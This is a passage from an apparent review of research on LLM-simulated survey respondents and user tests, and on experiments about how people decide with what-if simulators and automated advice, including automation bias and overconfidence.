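Most of the 75% accuracy comes from the way the score is calculated. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly over a seven-point scale. Answering 4 for everybody is then wrong by 1.7 points on average and scores 0.71. If people choose only 3, 4 and 5, in equal numbers, the same answer scores 0.89. Yet giving everybody the same answer shows nothing about how people differ from each other. In the Columbia results, GPT-4.1 without any personal data had 88% of the full twins' advantage over random answers. Adding demographics raised this to 98%, and the remaining difference could easily be chance.

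Correlation measures whether twins can tell people apart. The personal data improved it, but it was still low. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 means that the twins put two randomly chosen customers in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This could be of some use to a firm deciding which thousand of its million customers to phone first, but it is nearly useless for finding out what one of them thinks.

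Often a company wants only the average. The twins' average answer differed from the real average by 0.352 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers. If a researcher instead asks n people chosen at random, the expected squared error of their average is 1/n, in squared standard deviations. The twins do as well as n people when

1/n = 0.352² ≈ 0.124

which gives n ≈ 8. Peng and colleagues round this to ten. Even eight is generous, because squaring an average error gives less than averaging the squared errors. Comparing average absolute errors directly gives about five people. Park and colleagues' best agents, with Opus 5.5, had an average error of 0.16 on the General Social Survey, which the first calculation converts into about 39 people.

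### Five distortions, and whether newer models remove them

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers. First, the answers were too alike. They varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of GPT-4.1 with no personal data than to those of the people the twins represented. Second, the answers were stereotyped, and were closer to those of twins built from demographics alone than to the real person's. Third, they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Fourth, they favoured certain opinions, such as trusting other people and accepting algorithms in hiring. Fifth, they were too rational and too well informed, often with perfect scores on factual questions that people got wrong.

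The twins' results also depended on how well known the experiment was. People tend to stay with whatever option is preselected for them, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because GPT-4.1's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. A vendor that validates its agents by reproducing well-known experiments may therefore be testing what the model has memorized.

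Part of the difficulty is that people are hard to predict. The Columbia team gave the same personal data to a conventional machine-learning program and trained it on up to 650 participants' answers to the question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers still stayed below 0.29. The twins matched the program's performance after training on about 180 people, which makes them useful to a company that cannot run the survey.

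Changing the model didn't fix the twins' poor accuracy. The team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Park and colleagues repeated several of the Columbia tests with Opus 5.5 and got better results. Agents built from demographics still agreed more with a generic simulation (75% of answers) than with their own human (61%). Agents built from interviews and surveys agreed more with their own human (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). They also agreed more with the person than with the demographic stereotype, and the gaps in accuracy by education and income shrank. They were still too rational in the economic games. The improvement could come from the newer model, the interviews or easier questions. Nobody has yet run Opus 5.5 on the Columbia material to find out which.

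### Familiar questions and new ones

Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) compared familiar and unfamiliar questions in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a report for the polling firm Verasight. They built 1,000 agents from census records, added likely political attitudes from real surveys, and used GPT-5.4 to generate the agents' answers to 16 questions. On approval of President Trump, the agents came within 2.1 percentage points of real polls, about as close as a second poll would. On whether people had heard of recent events in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training, the agents' answers were off by 12.8 points. A question about a product nobody has seen yet is more like the Venezuela question than the approval question. In an earlier test with GPT-5.2, the average error was 14.5 points across 52 questions about health care, education, technology and other topics.

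Errors in different groups can cancel out, as those in different seasons did in Lund. Across the 16 questions, the average error was 6.6 points for the whole population but 13.8 for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because the agents' answers were too close to an even split in both parties. A company that tests a message on each of its customer segments could have the same problem. Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7, and Simile charges more for larger panels. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from these results, but they agree with the Columbia team's.

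Simulations do better when they start from a real measurement. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the published national result of a survey question and asked how a particular group, such as an age band, had answered. On opinion surveys, the models correctly predicted whether the group was above or below the national figure 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple statistical model. On new questions, Opus 5.5 put only 3.3% of answers under the wrong option. Most of this accuracy came from the national result, and a company with a new product has no such figure.

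Imam's company sells a competing model, which tied with Claude on the opinion surveys and did worse on new questions. Imam also used it to predict how passengers would respond to a planned metro closure. Transport planners' usual formula predicts that 9.3% of affected riders would change their behaviour. Starting from that formula, the model predicted 11.8%. Without it, the model predicted 45%, and its answers barely changed with the length of the delay. The closure hasn't happened yet, but Imam has fixed the prediction and the scoring rule in advance, which few vendors do.

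Gallup, the American polling company, is running its own checks with Simile. Marlar and Ritter explain in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel have given in-depth interviews since autumn 2025, and that Gallup compares the resulting agents' answers with those of real panel members. It plans to measure how accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics, and how quickly agents go out of date. These are the right things to test because they would show when the agents' answers are valid. So far Gallup has described the early results only as close enough "to warrant continued exploration", especially on questions near the interview topics, and gave no error figures with that statement. It says it won't use simulated answers in its published population estimates. But Gallup has a commercial interest in the results, because it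 is developing new sets of agents with Simile, whose website already has a joint waiting list for customers.

### Where people click

Designers often show people a picture of a web page and ask where they would click first to complete a task. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) had GPT-4.1 repeat 12 such studies from real companies and organisations, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks. The distribution of simulated clicks differed significantly from the real one in 53% of tasks. Some of the other 47% may also have differed, since a test can miss a real difference. The most popular spot was the same for GPT-4.1 and the human participants in 71% of tasks.

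GPT-4.1 typically put nearly all its clicks on one element whose label resembled the wording of the task. Real people clicked on an average of nine different spots per task, compared with 5.4 in the simulation. Some misread a label, some expected a banner to be clickable, and some gave up looking and went to the contact page. The simulation largely missed these clicks, which are the ones a designer runs the test to discover. It missed them even though the researchers had given it something a company testing a new page would not have, a list of places to click that included every spot real participants had chosen.

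GPT-5.2 spread its clicks a little more widely, but overall they were no closer to people's clicks. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, a user-testing company whose customers supplied the data and which could lose business to simulated users. They declare no competing interests. Tests of two OpenAI models are not enough to support their conclusion that language models are inherently unsuited to this work, but the missed clicks are concrete enough to take seriously.

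### Augur: the right complaints and the wrong decision

Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, describe a system they built at PayPal to simulate how the public would react to a product or policy change. The system reads documents about the change, invents people who would be affected, and has them post and reply to one another for several rounds. It then recommends one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment (release to some groups only) or mitigate (release with measures to limit the harm). The researchers tested it on 50 real past decisions, ten for each action, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

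For 16 of the 50 cases, they found a record of how the public had reacted. Four AI models, acting as judges, estimated that the simulated public had raised between 67% and 90% of the real concerns. But the full system's recommendation matched the real outcome in only 40% of the 50 cases when it ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and in 36% when it ran on GPT-5.2. In its default set-up, which mixes Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, its recommendation matched in 14%, worse than guessing.

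These results are compatible. The 67% to 90% is the share of real concerns that the simulation anticipated. It excludes any concerns the simulation invented, so a simulated public that complained about everything would score close to 100%. A company also can't tell from a list of complaints which ones will force it to retreat. Customers object to almost every price rise, and most price rises go ahead. Augur seems to have given complaints too much weight, since it recommended mitigation in 62% to 80% of cases when the right figure was 20%. Also, 22 of the 50 outcomes depended mainly on regulators, engineering or business results, which a simulated public cannot determine.

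Some of the failure occurred because the instructions for the final recommendation named the five actions without properly defining them. When the researchers gave models the same case material but added definitions and a warning against hedging, Sonnet 5 rose from 46% to 80%, Opus 4.8 from 44% to 68% and GPT-5.2 from 38% to 66%. Sonnet 5 recommended mitigation 36 times out of 50 before the change and 16 times after it. A manager who gets a strange recommendation from such a tool should therefore first check whether the model interprets the options as she does.

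To test whether the simulated reaction itself helped, the researchers kept the definitions and compared recommendations based on the decision's title alone with recommendations that also used the simulation. GPT-5.2 improved from 46% to 66%, but Opus 4.8 fell from 84% to 80%. The average gain across four models was 5.5 points, just short of the 6-point threshold for success that the researchers had set in advance. Opus 4.8's 84% from titles alone is suspicious. These were real events, and the model may have read how some of them ended, which wouldn't help it with future decisions. Opus 4.8 had also helped the researchers label the outcomes.

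### Finding flaws without faithful answers

Simulated respondents can be useful even if their answers are wrong. In *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) use them to find faults in surveys and experiments before any real person takes part. Fifty simulated participants, all run on the open model GLM-5.2, write out their reasoning before each answer. Claude Opus 4.8 then reads the reasoning and looks for questions the participants interpret differently.

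One survey asked how often people had come across AI-made content in the past month. A simulated participant who knew little about AI chose "not sure", because he might not recognise such content. Another chose "often", because she was good at spotting it. The question mixes up how much AI content people see with how much they notice. A researcher can see this flaw once it is pointed out, whether or not real people with those backgrounds would have answered that way.

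Four of the researchers rated criticisms of this survey from 0 to 3. Those from the simulation averaged 2.44, and those from a pilot with six paid people averaged 1.53. Claude Opus 4.6, which read the survey without any simulation, averaged 2.31, but its difference from the simulation could be due to chance. The simulation found 49 moderate or serious problems that Opus 4.6 missed, while Opus 4.6 found 11 that the simulation missed. These results are promising, but the researchers were rating their own system, which also used a newer Claude model than Opus 4.6. The newer model, rather than the simulated participants, may account for some of the 49 problems.

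Twelve experienced researchers then tried the system on their own studies. One was preparing a survey about women's access to digital finance in Ethiopia, with questions about whether a wife could use her husband's phone. The system pointed out that many of the women in the target group were widowed or had never married, and suggested asking who controlled the phone, since this might be a brother or a son. The researchers did not always accept the system's severity ratings, lowering them 199 times and raising them 51 times. Five of the eleven who answered a question about time said the process took longer than reviewing the study on their own.

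### Uses nobody planned

The Ethiopian case is encouraging for designers who hope simulated users will reveal uses they never thought of. The system exposed a wrong assumption about who the users were by generating people with varied circumstances and checking whether the questions fitted them. A product team could do much the same with an app designed as if everyone has a bank account.

People who behave oddly are harder to simulate, and unplanned uses tend to come from them. Park and colleagues found that answers from demographic agents had 0.70 of the spread of real people's answers. If answers follow a bell curve, about one real person in 22 is more than two standard deviations from the average, but only about one demographic agent in 230 is that far out. For agents based on interviews and surveys, the spread is 0.87 of the real one, and about one agent in 47 is that far out. A company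 could make up for this by running more agents, provided that the odd behaviour occurs among them at all. In the click study by Kuric and colleagues, it often didn't. Participants simulated one at a time, each with an individual profile, chose an average of 1.2 different spots per task, compared with nine for real people. People also use products in unexpected ways because they misunderstand them, which agents that know too much will rarely do.

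Companies also use simulated users to test AI agents before release. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 studies for industry partners, including one of an AI assistant for drivers. The researchers created 50 simulated drivers in two versions, one that volunteers its travel preferences and one that mentions them only when asked. When the driver wanted to cancel a stop, the assistant met the preferences of drivers who volunteered them more often, by 18 to 44 percentage points. This result held whether GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash played the driver, but the three models gave conflicting results on a task about a breakfast stop.

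This is a plausible fault in the assistant, which probably should ask more questions. Engineers can look into it without knowing how many real drivers are reticent. But Zhu and colleagues did not compare the simulated drivers with real ones, and they present their findings as hypotheses to test on people. Agreement between three language models is weak evidence, because all three may misrepresent drivers in the same way. Simulation results also depend heavily on the description given to the model. In another of the 12 studies, simulated clients preferred one revision of a contract by 17 points. When the researchers left out the clients' descriptions, the other revision won by 16, though the prompts differed in other ways too.

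The reticent driver was also the researchers' own idea. They wrote the trait into the simulation and measured its effect, so the test covered a use that somebody had already thought of. None of these studies tested whether simulated users can discover uses that nobody has thought of. To test that, a company would have to record every use the simulated users came up with before release, then compare the list with what customers did afterwards.

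## Experiments on people who decide with a simulation tool

People can make poor decisions with a simulator even when its output closely matches meter readings. Experimenters test a tool's effect on people's judgement by comparing the decisions they make with and without it. Most of these experiments use small models of a business or a hospital, and many date from the 1980s and 1990s, when what-if analysis was new to most offices.

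### Planning production with and without a model

Davis and Kottemann (1994), in *User Perceptions of Decision Support Effectiveness*, had 45 managers plan production for an imaginary factory, with and without a what-if model.

The factory had three costs. It paid for changing the size of its workforce, for making more or less than the workforce could produce in normal hours, and for holding more or less stock than it needed. These costs rise steeply, so that doubling a gap roughly quadruples what it costs. Changing the workforce from W₁ to W₂ people, for example, costs

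64.3 (W₂ − W₁)² dollars

Suppose the factory will need 18 more workers by the end of the summer. Leaving other costs aside, hiring them in two groups of nine costs 2 × 64.3 × 81, or about $10,400. Waiting and then hiring all 18 at once costs 64.3 × 324, or about $20,800, while hiring six groups of three costs only about $3,500. A good planner therefore starts early and hires in small steps. The what-if model computes the cost of any plan a manager enters, but it doesn't suggest the gradual plan to a manager who hasn't thought of it.

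On average, the managers' costs with the model did not differ significantly from their costs without it. The model helped 26 managers and hurt 19, a split that could easily occur by chance. Yet 39 of the 45 (87%) believed it had helped them. Before seeing their results, 16 of the 19 who did worse with the model (84%) believed it had helped, and 14 still believed so afterwards. The two percentages are similar, so whether a manager believed the model had helped had almost nothing to do with whether it had.

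The 14 who kept their belief may have been reasonable, since anyone can plan badly once with a good tool and a single poor result is weak evidence against it. But the managers were already sure of the model when they had little more than their own impressions to go on, and those impressions turned out to be uninformative.

### A better rule that people ignored

In a second experiment, 52 MBA students could also use a simple rule that recommended a plan. Following it would have cut their average cost from about $6.6 million to $0.47 million, but they mostly ignored it. *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis* (Davis, Kotteman and colleagues, 1996) reports that people offered the rule saw no significant difference in effectiveness between using it and doing their own what-if analysis.

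The MBA students used their own judgement to choose plans, tried them out on the what-if model and thought too highly of the results. People who worry about simulators usually have a different failure in mind, in which a planner accepts a wrong forecast without thinking and so gives up her judgement to the tool. The model recommended nothing, so the students could not over-rely on it by following bad advice. They did under-rely on the rule, which would have served them far better than their own plans. Complacency explains little here because it depends on how people divide their attention, and the students had only one task.

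The two failures need different remedies. Warning staff that the simulator may be wrong could help those who defer to it. The warning would do little for a manager who makes poor plans with an accurate simulator, and it might make her even less willing to follow a good rule. She would need to see how her plans compare with the rule's, probably over many decisions, since one round of results changed few minds in the first experiment.

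### Why trying out plans might inflate confidence

Davis and colleagues proposed two explanations for the managers' misplaced confidence. One is the illusion of control, which the psychologist Ellen Langer described in 1975. People who take an active part in something that depends partly on chance come to expect more success than the odds justify. In one of Langer's experiments, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket asked several times as much money to sell it as people who had been given one. Typing plans into a model also takes active involvement and effort, so it may feel like control over the result.

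The other explanation is that a what-if model makes success easier to imagine. A manager who tries twenty plans will see several succeed on the screen, and people tend to judge an event more likely when they can picture it easily. The review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. According to the review, this happens because they temporarily assume the possibility is true and then look at how well it fits the evidence. What-if analysis involves a similar assumption, since a manager who wants to find out what happens if sales grow by a tenth has to treat that growth as a fact while the model runs.

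Davis and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the explanations. Everyone would receive the same ten plans, which some people would type into the model and others would only read. Within each group, only some people would see the predicted results. If typing inflates confidence, people who typed should be more confident even when they saw no results, and if picturing success inflates it, people who saw results should be more confident even when they typed nothing. The team planned to run the experiment in summer 1996 with at least 60 business students, but does not appear to have published any results.

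Even if they had run it, the result might have been ambiguous. Someone who types in a plan may start imagining how it will turn out, even if the screen doesn't show her the outcome. And people who see a good model's predictions have learned something, so they ought to be more confident than people who don't. To call their confidence an illusion, an experimenter would also need to measure how good their decisions were.

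Kahai, Solieri and Felo (1998), in *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control*, came closer to an answer. In their laboratory experiment, people had inflated expectations of success when they took an active part in building a model and entering its data, when they were familiar with the model and the situation, or when the problem's wording favoured the textbook solution. This supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second, because they didn't report on seeing predicted results as a cause. No published experiment seems to have separated the two.

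Kahai and colleagues also found that people with higher expectations were less inclined to think further before making their final decision. These people were more inclined to refine the model they had and less inclined to build another one. If this happens at work, confident teams would keep refining a model that leaves out something important, such as the sideways force of people walking on a bridge. In the experiment, though, inflated expectations were not associated with better or worse decisions.

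### Experiments in which confidence did not rise

Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect. In *The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence*, Melone, McGuire and colleagues (1993) had people manage a company's liquid assets for 24 periods and gave half of them a what-if tool. The tool generally made no significant difference to performance or confidence. The worst quarter of its users were more confident than the worst quarter of those without it, which fits Davis and Kottemann's results. But the best quarter of its users were also more confident than their counterparts, and their performance justified that confidence.

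Melone and colleagues also measured confidence in several ways. People seemed more overconfident when they rated their confidence on a scale than when they estimated how often they would be right. Some of the overconfidence in this research may therefore come from how experimenters ask about confidence.

Most of these experiments are short, so people may not have had time to learn what the tool was good for. *Decision Support System Effectiveness*, by Sharda, Barr and McDonnell (1988), is an exception. Teams of three students ran companies in a business game for eight weeks, and those with a decision support system (software that models the business) made significantly better decisions. They were slower at first, but the difference in speed disappeared after the third week. They also reported more confidence, though not significantly more. One class had the software and another did not, so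 other differences between the classes may have contributed.

People can also fail to notice that a tool has helped them. In *DSS Effectiveness in Marketing Resource Allocation Decisions*, people decided how to divide a sales force's effort and which customers to target. Those with good model-based tools made objectively better decisions than those with only Excel, but they did not necessarily rate their decisions or their decision process more highly. Expert judges, standing in for senior managers, also struggled to tell which decisions were good. A company that judges a simulator by whether staff like it, or by whether directors find the resulting plans sensible, may therefore keep a useless tool or drop a valuable one.

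### Helping to build the model

Consultants often say that clients learn most from a simulation by helping to build it. Monks, Robinson and Kotiadis (2014), in *Learning from Discrete-Event Simulation*, tested this with 64 business students and a model of a hospital emergency department. Each student played the client while a researcher operated the software. The reusers received a finished model and spent most of their 75 minutes trying out changes. The hurried builders also had 75 minutes but spent most of it helping to develop the model from a single queue, which left 15 minutes for experiments. The unhurried builders had two hours, enough time to help build the model and experiment with it properly.

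The main lesson was that a manager who insists on keeping staff fully occupied will get very long queues. At the pharmacy counter, the two extra customers an hour more than tripled the wait but raised the share of time the pharmacist was busy only from 80% to 93%. The students typically began in favour of full occupation, and about two-thirds of each group came to favour it less. Overall, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their attitudes changed. Among the students who came to favour full occupation less, the unhurried builders changed the most, but this is weak evidence because Monks and colleagues accepted a one-in-ten risk of a false alarm, double the usual risk.

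Building had a clearer effect on how critically the students examined the model. Of the 20 unhurried builders, 19 tested something that was not on the researchers' list, compared with 9 of the 20 reusers. Ten builders and only one reuser tested how the model simplified the work of doctors and nurses who look after several patients at once. Builders had also watched the results change as the model grew, while reusers had seen only the finished version and met no surprises. In the early versions, patients with serious injuries spent longer in the department than those with minor ones. This reversed once the model gave serious cases priority, and one student asked, "Where is the mistake in the model?", although there was none.

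A minority still learned the wrong lesson. One unhurried builder moved staff around, and the simulator correctly showed performance falling. She seemed embarrassed, passed over the result quickly and added more staff, which improved performance. From then on she tried only changes of that sort, avoiding further evidence against her first idea.

The students then worked on eight new problems without the simulator (Monks, Robinson and Kotiadis, 2015, *Can involving clients in simulation studies help them solve their future problems?*). Four were about healthcare, two about call centres and two about food factories. A problem counted as solved only if the student gave both the right answer and the right reason.

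In one problem, the task was to shorten waiting times at several regional police call centres. The best option was to merge them, because staff who share a queue don't stand idle while callers wait for someone else. For example, if two pharmacy counters each have one pharmacist and twelve customers an hour, people wait 16 minutes on average. If both pharmacists serve a single line, the average falls to about 7 minutes. One reuser wanted to split the call centres into smaller regions instead, and rated her confidence at eight out of nine.

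Monks and colleagues reported how much the students overestimated their success, so we can work out how many problems the students thought they had solved.

| Group | Time | Problems solved, out of 8 | Problems they thought they had solved | Share of errors made with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusers | 75 minutes | 2.5 | 6.3 | 37% |
| Hurried builders | 75 minutes | 2.3 | 7.1 | 56% |
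| Unhurried builders | 2 hours | 3.4 | 7.0 | 49% |

Building the model did not help students solve new problems when they had no more time than the others. Builders who had 45 extra minutes solved about one more problem than the others, and Monks and colleagues think the extra time made the difference. Students did worse on problems that were less like the hospital, solving 44% of the healthcare problems and 13% of the factory ones. They took the test straight after the session, so it doesn't show how much they would have remembered a year later.

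The evidence that builders were overconfident is mixed. Hurried builders made a clearly larger share of their errors with high confidence than reusers did. For unhurried builders the difference was borderline, and it was no longer significant when the researchers counted only ratings of eight or nine as high confidence. Unhurried builders also overestimated their overall success by 45 percentage points, about the same as the reusers' 47. Monks and colleagues suggest that builders may take pride in a model they helped to make, or that reusers may distrust one they did not.

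Every group in the experiment used a simulator, so the results can't show whether simulation made the students overconfident. People commonly overrate themselves on hard questions, and these students used a rating scale, which Melone and colleagues had found to inflate confidence. The experiment does suggest that checking a model's assumptions doesn't protect people from overrating themselves afterwards. The unhurried builders examined the model more critically than the reusers, but they still got more than half of the new problems wrong while believing they had solved nearly all of them.

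Managers might do worse than students on new problems. Monks and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bakken, Gould and Kim in which students and managers played two business games with the same underlying structure. In the first game, the managers acted as they would have in real life, while the students tried many approaches and often went bankrupt. In the second, the students did much better. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that experience can stop people from using a simulator to test what they already believe.

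### Cases where simulation improved decisions

Tako, Tsioptsias and Robinson, in *Can we learn from simplified simulation models?*, included people without a simulator. Their students considered a plan for an ambulance service to send more calls to a clinical team for a second assessment. The right conclusion was that the service could meet its targets without the increase. Of the 29 students who used a simulation and answered questions before and after, 15 moved towards this conclusion and 4 moved away from it. Of the 10 who had worked out a description of the problem but had no simulation to run, none moved towards it and 3 moved away.

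Confidence changed significantly only among the students without a simulation, which Tako and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. This fits the idea that active involvement inflates confidence better than the idea that what-if tools do, since these students had worked for an hour and a half on their own model and had seen no results from it. However, the evidence is weaker than the number of students suggests, because all the students worked in nine groups, three per condition, and group members will have influenced each other's answers.

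Some of the simulation users had a fairly complete model of the ambulance service, while others had a simplified one whose results only approximated those of the first. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the results. Users of the simplified model rated their model slightly more representative of the real service than the other group rated theirs, though this difference fell just short of significance. With 13 students using one model and 16 the other, the experiment could have missed a real difference in trust, but nothing in the answers suggests that users of the simplified model noticed that it was cruder.

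Whether a simulation seems to help also depends on the comparison. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Efficacy of Visual Interactive Simulation* (Bell and O'Keefe, 1995), 51 people allocated trucks in a mine using a simulation they could watch, pause and change as it ran. They did well compared with the answers they had given before using the simulation, but badly compared with the known best solution, which the researchers had found through systematic experiments. A mining company would gain from letting its managers play with such a model, but more from having an analyst run it systematically.

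People who found a correct solution to the truck problem tried fewer alternatives than people who didn't. They may have simply stopped once they had a good answer, so this doesn't show that trying fewer alternatives is better. But it does mean that a long list of scenarios in a report is poor evidence of a good decision.

Vendors often promote simulators with animations of moving trucks or patients. Bell and O'Keefe's participants strongly preferred the animation, and those who used it worked more efficiently, but they were no more likely to be right. *Designing effective simulation-based decision support systems* (1995) found that people solved a problem more effectively with visual, interactive simulations than with a traditional one, but a small pilot study from 1989, cited in Gogi, Tako and Robinson's *An Experimental Investigation into the Role of Simulation Models in Generating Insights*,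 found that people with visual simulations were slower and less accurate.

Gogi and colleagues ran an experiment with a model of the British health service's telephone line for non-emergencies. Some students saw only an animation, some saw only statistical results and some had no model. The students who saw statistics reached a sudden understanding of the problem no more often than those who saw the animation, but they reached it faster.

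Animation may be more useful for noticing that a simulator is wrong. Gogi and colleagues describe two experiments from the 1990s in which students looked for faulty behaviour in a model. The students did better with moving pictures than with still ones or changing bar charts, and they spotted problems more accurately when the animation ran slowly. Tako and colleagues cite a 2014 comparison in which people found errors more easily in a two-dimensional display than in a three-dimensional one. A realistic display of a factory may therefore do more to impress directors than to help people check the model.

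Simulation can also help people understand probabilities. Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, asked when people judge a probability better from experience than from a description. They gave people seven well-known probability problems, with and without a simulator that produced one outcome after another. To see how this works, take the chance that two people in a group of 23 share a birthday. Most people guess far too low. The calculation is

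1 − (365 × 364 × … × 343)/365²³ ≈ 0.51

and it persuades hardly anyone who can't follow it. With a simulator, she presses a button, the program draws 23 random birthdays, and the screen shows whether any match. After fifty presses she has seen about 25 matches and needs no formula. Soyer, in *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes*, explains that the method relies on something people do remarkably well, which is to register how often things happen when they meet them one at a time.

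People gave more accurate answers after this simulated experience, including those with little statistical training. A second experiment, in which participants interpreted a statistical analysis for an investment, gave similar results. These results are probably the best evidence that a simulator can improve a person's own judgement rather than replace it. The benefit depends on the simulator being accurate, as a simulation of the birthday problem is. Someone who watches fifty simulated customers accept a new price will learn an acceptance rate just as easily, but that rate may be wrong.

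### Deciding after seeing AI-simulated outcomes

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how well people decide with and without outcomes simulated by a language model. Researchers have often compared simulated respondents with real ones, but they have not tested what a product manager does with the simulated answers. The nearest evidence is a 2022 pilot by Jakubik and colleagues, in which software predicted the profit from each option in a lending decision. Participants who saw these predictions followed the software's recommendations more often, especially when the recommendations were wrong.

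Hardly any of the older experiments tested this danger, because they were not designed to check whether people would notice a faulty simulator. Participants ran a few scenarios on a model with a handful of inputs, usually in an afternoon and with no job at stake. A manager who consults simulated customers can ask follow-up questions and get fluent reasons in reply, which might make success much easier to imagine than a column of costs did in 1994. The same software could help where Davis and Kottemann's managers failed, by proposing the gradual hiring plan they never thought to enter. It would then be giving advice, which people could follow even when it was wrong.

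## Experiments on people who receive automated advice

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people respond to wrong automated advice, at first because airlines were automating their cockpits. People in these experiments receive an alarm, a diagnosis or a recommendation from a machine that monitors instruments or assesses a case, rather than running a model themselves. The experimenters arrange for the machine to be wrong some of the time.

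### Missed failures and false prompts

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people do three jobs at once on a simplified flight simulator. They kept a marker on target by hand, managed the fuel by hand, and watched an automated system that dealt with faults on the engine gauges, stepping in whenever it missed one. The automation was equally reliable throughout for some people and alternated between high and low reliability for others. People with varying reliability caught 82% of the faults the automation missed, while those with constant reliability caught 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, people whose only job was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the faults the automation missed.

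Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. The students knew that the computer was good but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to report an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, its users followed it about 65% of the time. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the users could see the more reliable gauges on the screen.

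An aid like this can still be worth having. Suppose its users respond to every event it flags and to 59% of the events it misses. If it misses a share m of all events, they respond to

1 − 0.41m

of them, which is better than 97% as long as m is below about 7%. An aid that misses one event in twenty would therefore help overall, although this ignores the harm from its false prompts.

### Why attention drifts away

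The 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains both kinds of error by how people divide their attention. Someone doing several tasks at once can't watch everything. She gives more attention to the steering because neglecting it makes the marker drift off target at once. Neglecting the automated gauges usually has no bad result, since the automation rarely fails, so her trust in it grows. When it does fail, she may not be looking at the gauges, or she may look at them without taking in what they show.

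The second possibility helps explain why people follow a prompt that their own instruments contradict. In a 1998 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning that no other instrument supported. Many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared.

Office workers have an equally lopsided incentive not to check. If one forecast in 200 is wrong and each check takes three minutes, an analyst who stops checking saves about ten hours, on average, before the first error reaches her, and for most of that time her decision looks sensible.

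Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency in experts as well as novices. Experts also have to divide their attention, and they have often worked with a reliable aid for years. The review also found that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. The attention account predicts this, because practice with an aid that is nearly always right mostly repeats the experience that made people stop checking.

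Practice that includes the aid's failures works better than a warning alone. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated life-support system with software that diagnosed faults. All were told that the software could be wrong, and some also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers then measured how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis people looked at before accepting it. Those who had seen failures checked more, though still not everything they should have, and the people who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be the ones who checked least. The 2010 review nevertheless concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is compatible with this result if "prevent" means eliminate. The extra checking also takes time. If the software is right 95% of the time, 19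 of every 20 extra checks only confirm a correct diagnosis.

### Complacency with only one task

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed later studies and found automation bias even in people doing a single task, whom the 1993 result had suggested would be safe. The tasks were typically diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the advice was hard to check. Someone monitoring an alarm system can glance at a gauge to see whether it has missed something, but a doctor checking whether prescribing software has missed a dangerous combination of drugs has to look up each drug and compare it with everything else the patient takes. Lyell and Coiera therefore think the total mental load matters, whether it comes from several tasks or one difficult one. Their evidence is patchy, since few of the studies reported a statistical comparison with people working without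 the aid.

Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi directly measured how much people checked prescriptions in an experiment with medication alerts. People with the alerts spent a smaller share of their time looking at the information needed to verify that a prescription was safe. When the alerts were wrong, those who checked less made more prescribing errors.

Better software can make people check less. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, gave recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality for judging résumés. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve with experience. Those with the worse AI, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert and improved. Dell'Acqua, quoted by the HBS AI Institute, describes the danger as "falling asleep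 at the wheel". A company should therefore not expect human review to catch as large a share of the errors once the tool improves.

### Advice from AI

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations often make an AI more acceptable to people without making their decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias. Getting people to make an effort to verify the AI's output looked more promising. Their search terms included "automation bias" and "over-reliance", so the review is better evidence of what influences the problem than of how common it is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

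Explanations may fail because people take them as a reason to agree. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more recommendations, whether right or wrong. Teams did no better than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites other work in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem alone. Anyone can check a proposed route through a maze by tracing it with a finger, but there is no such easy check for a sales forecast.

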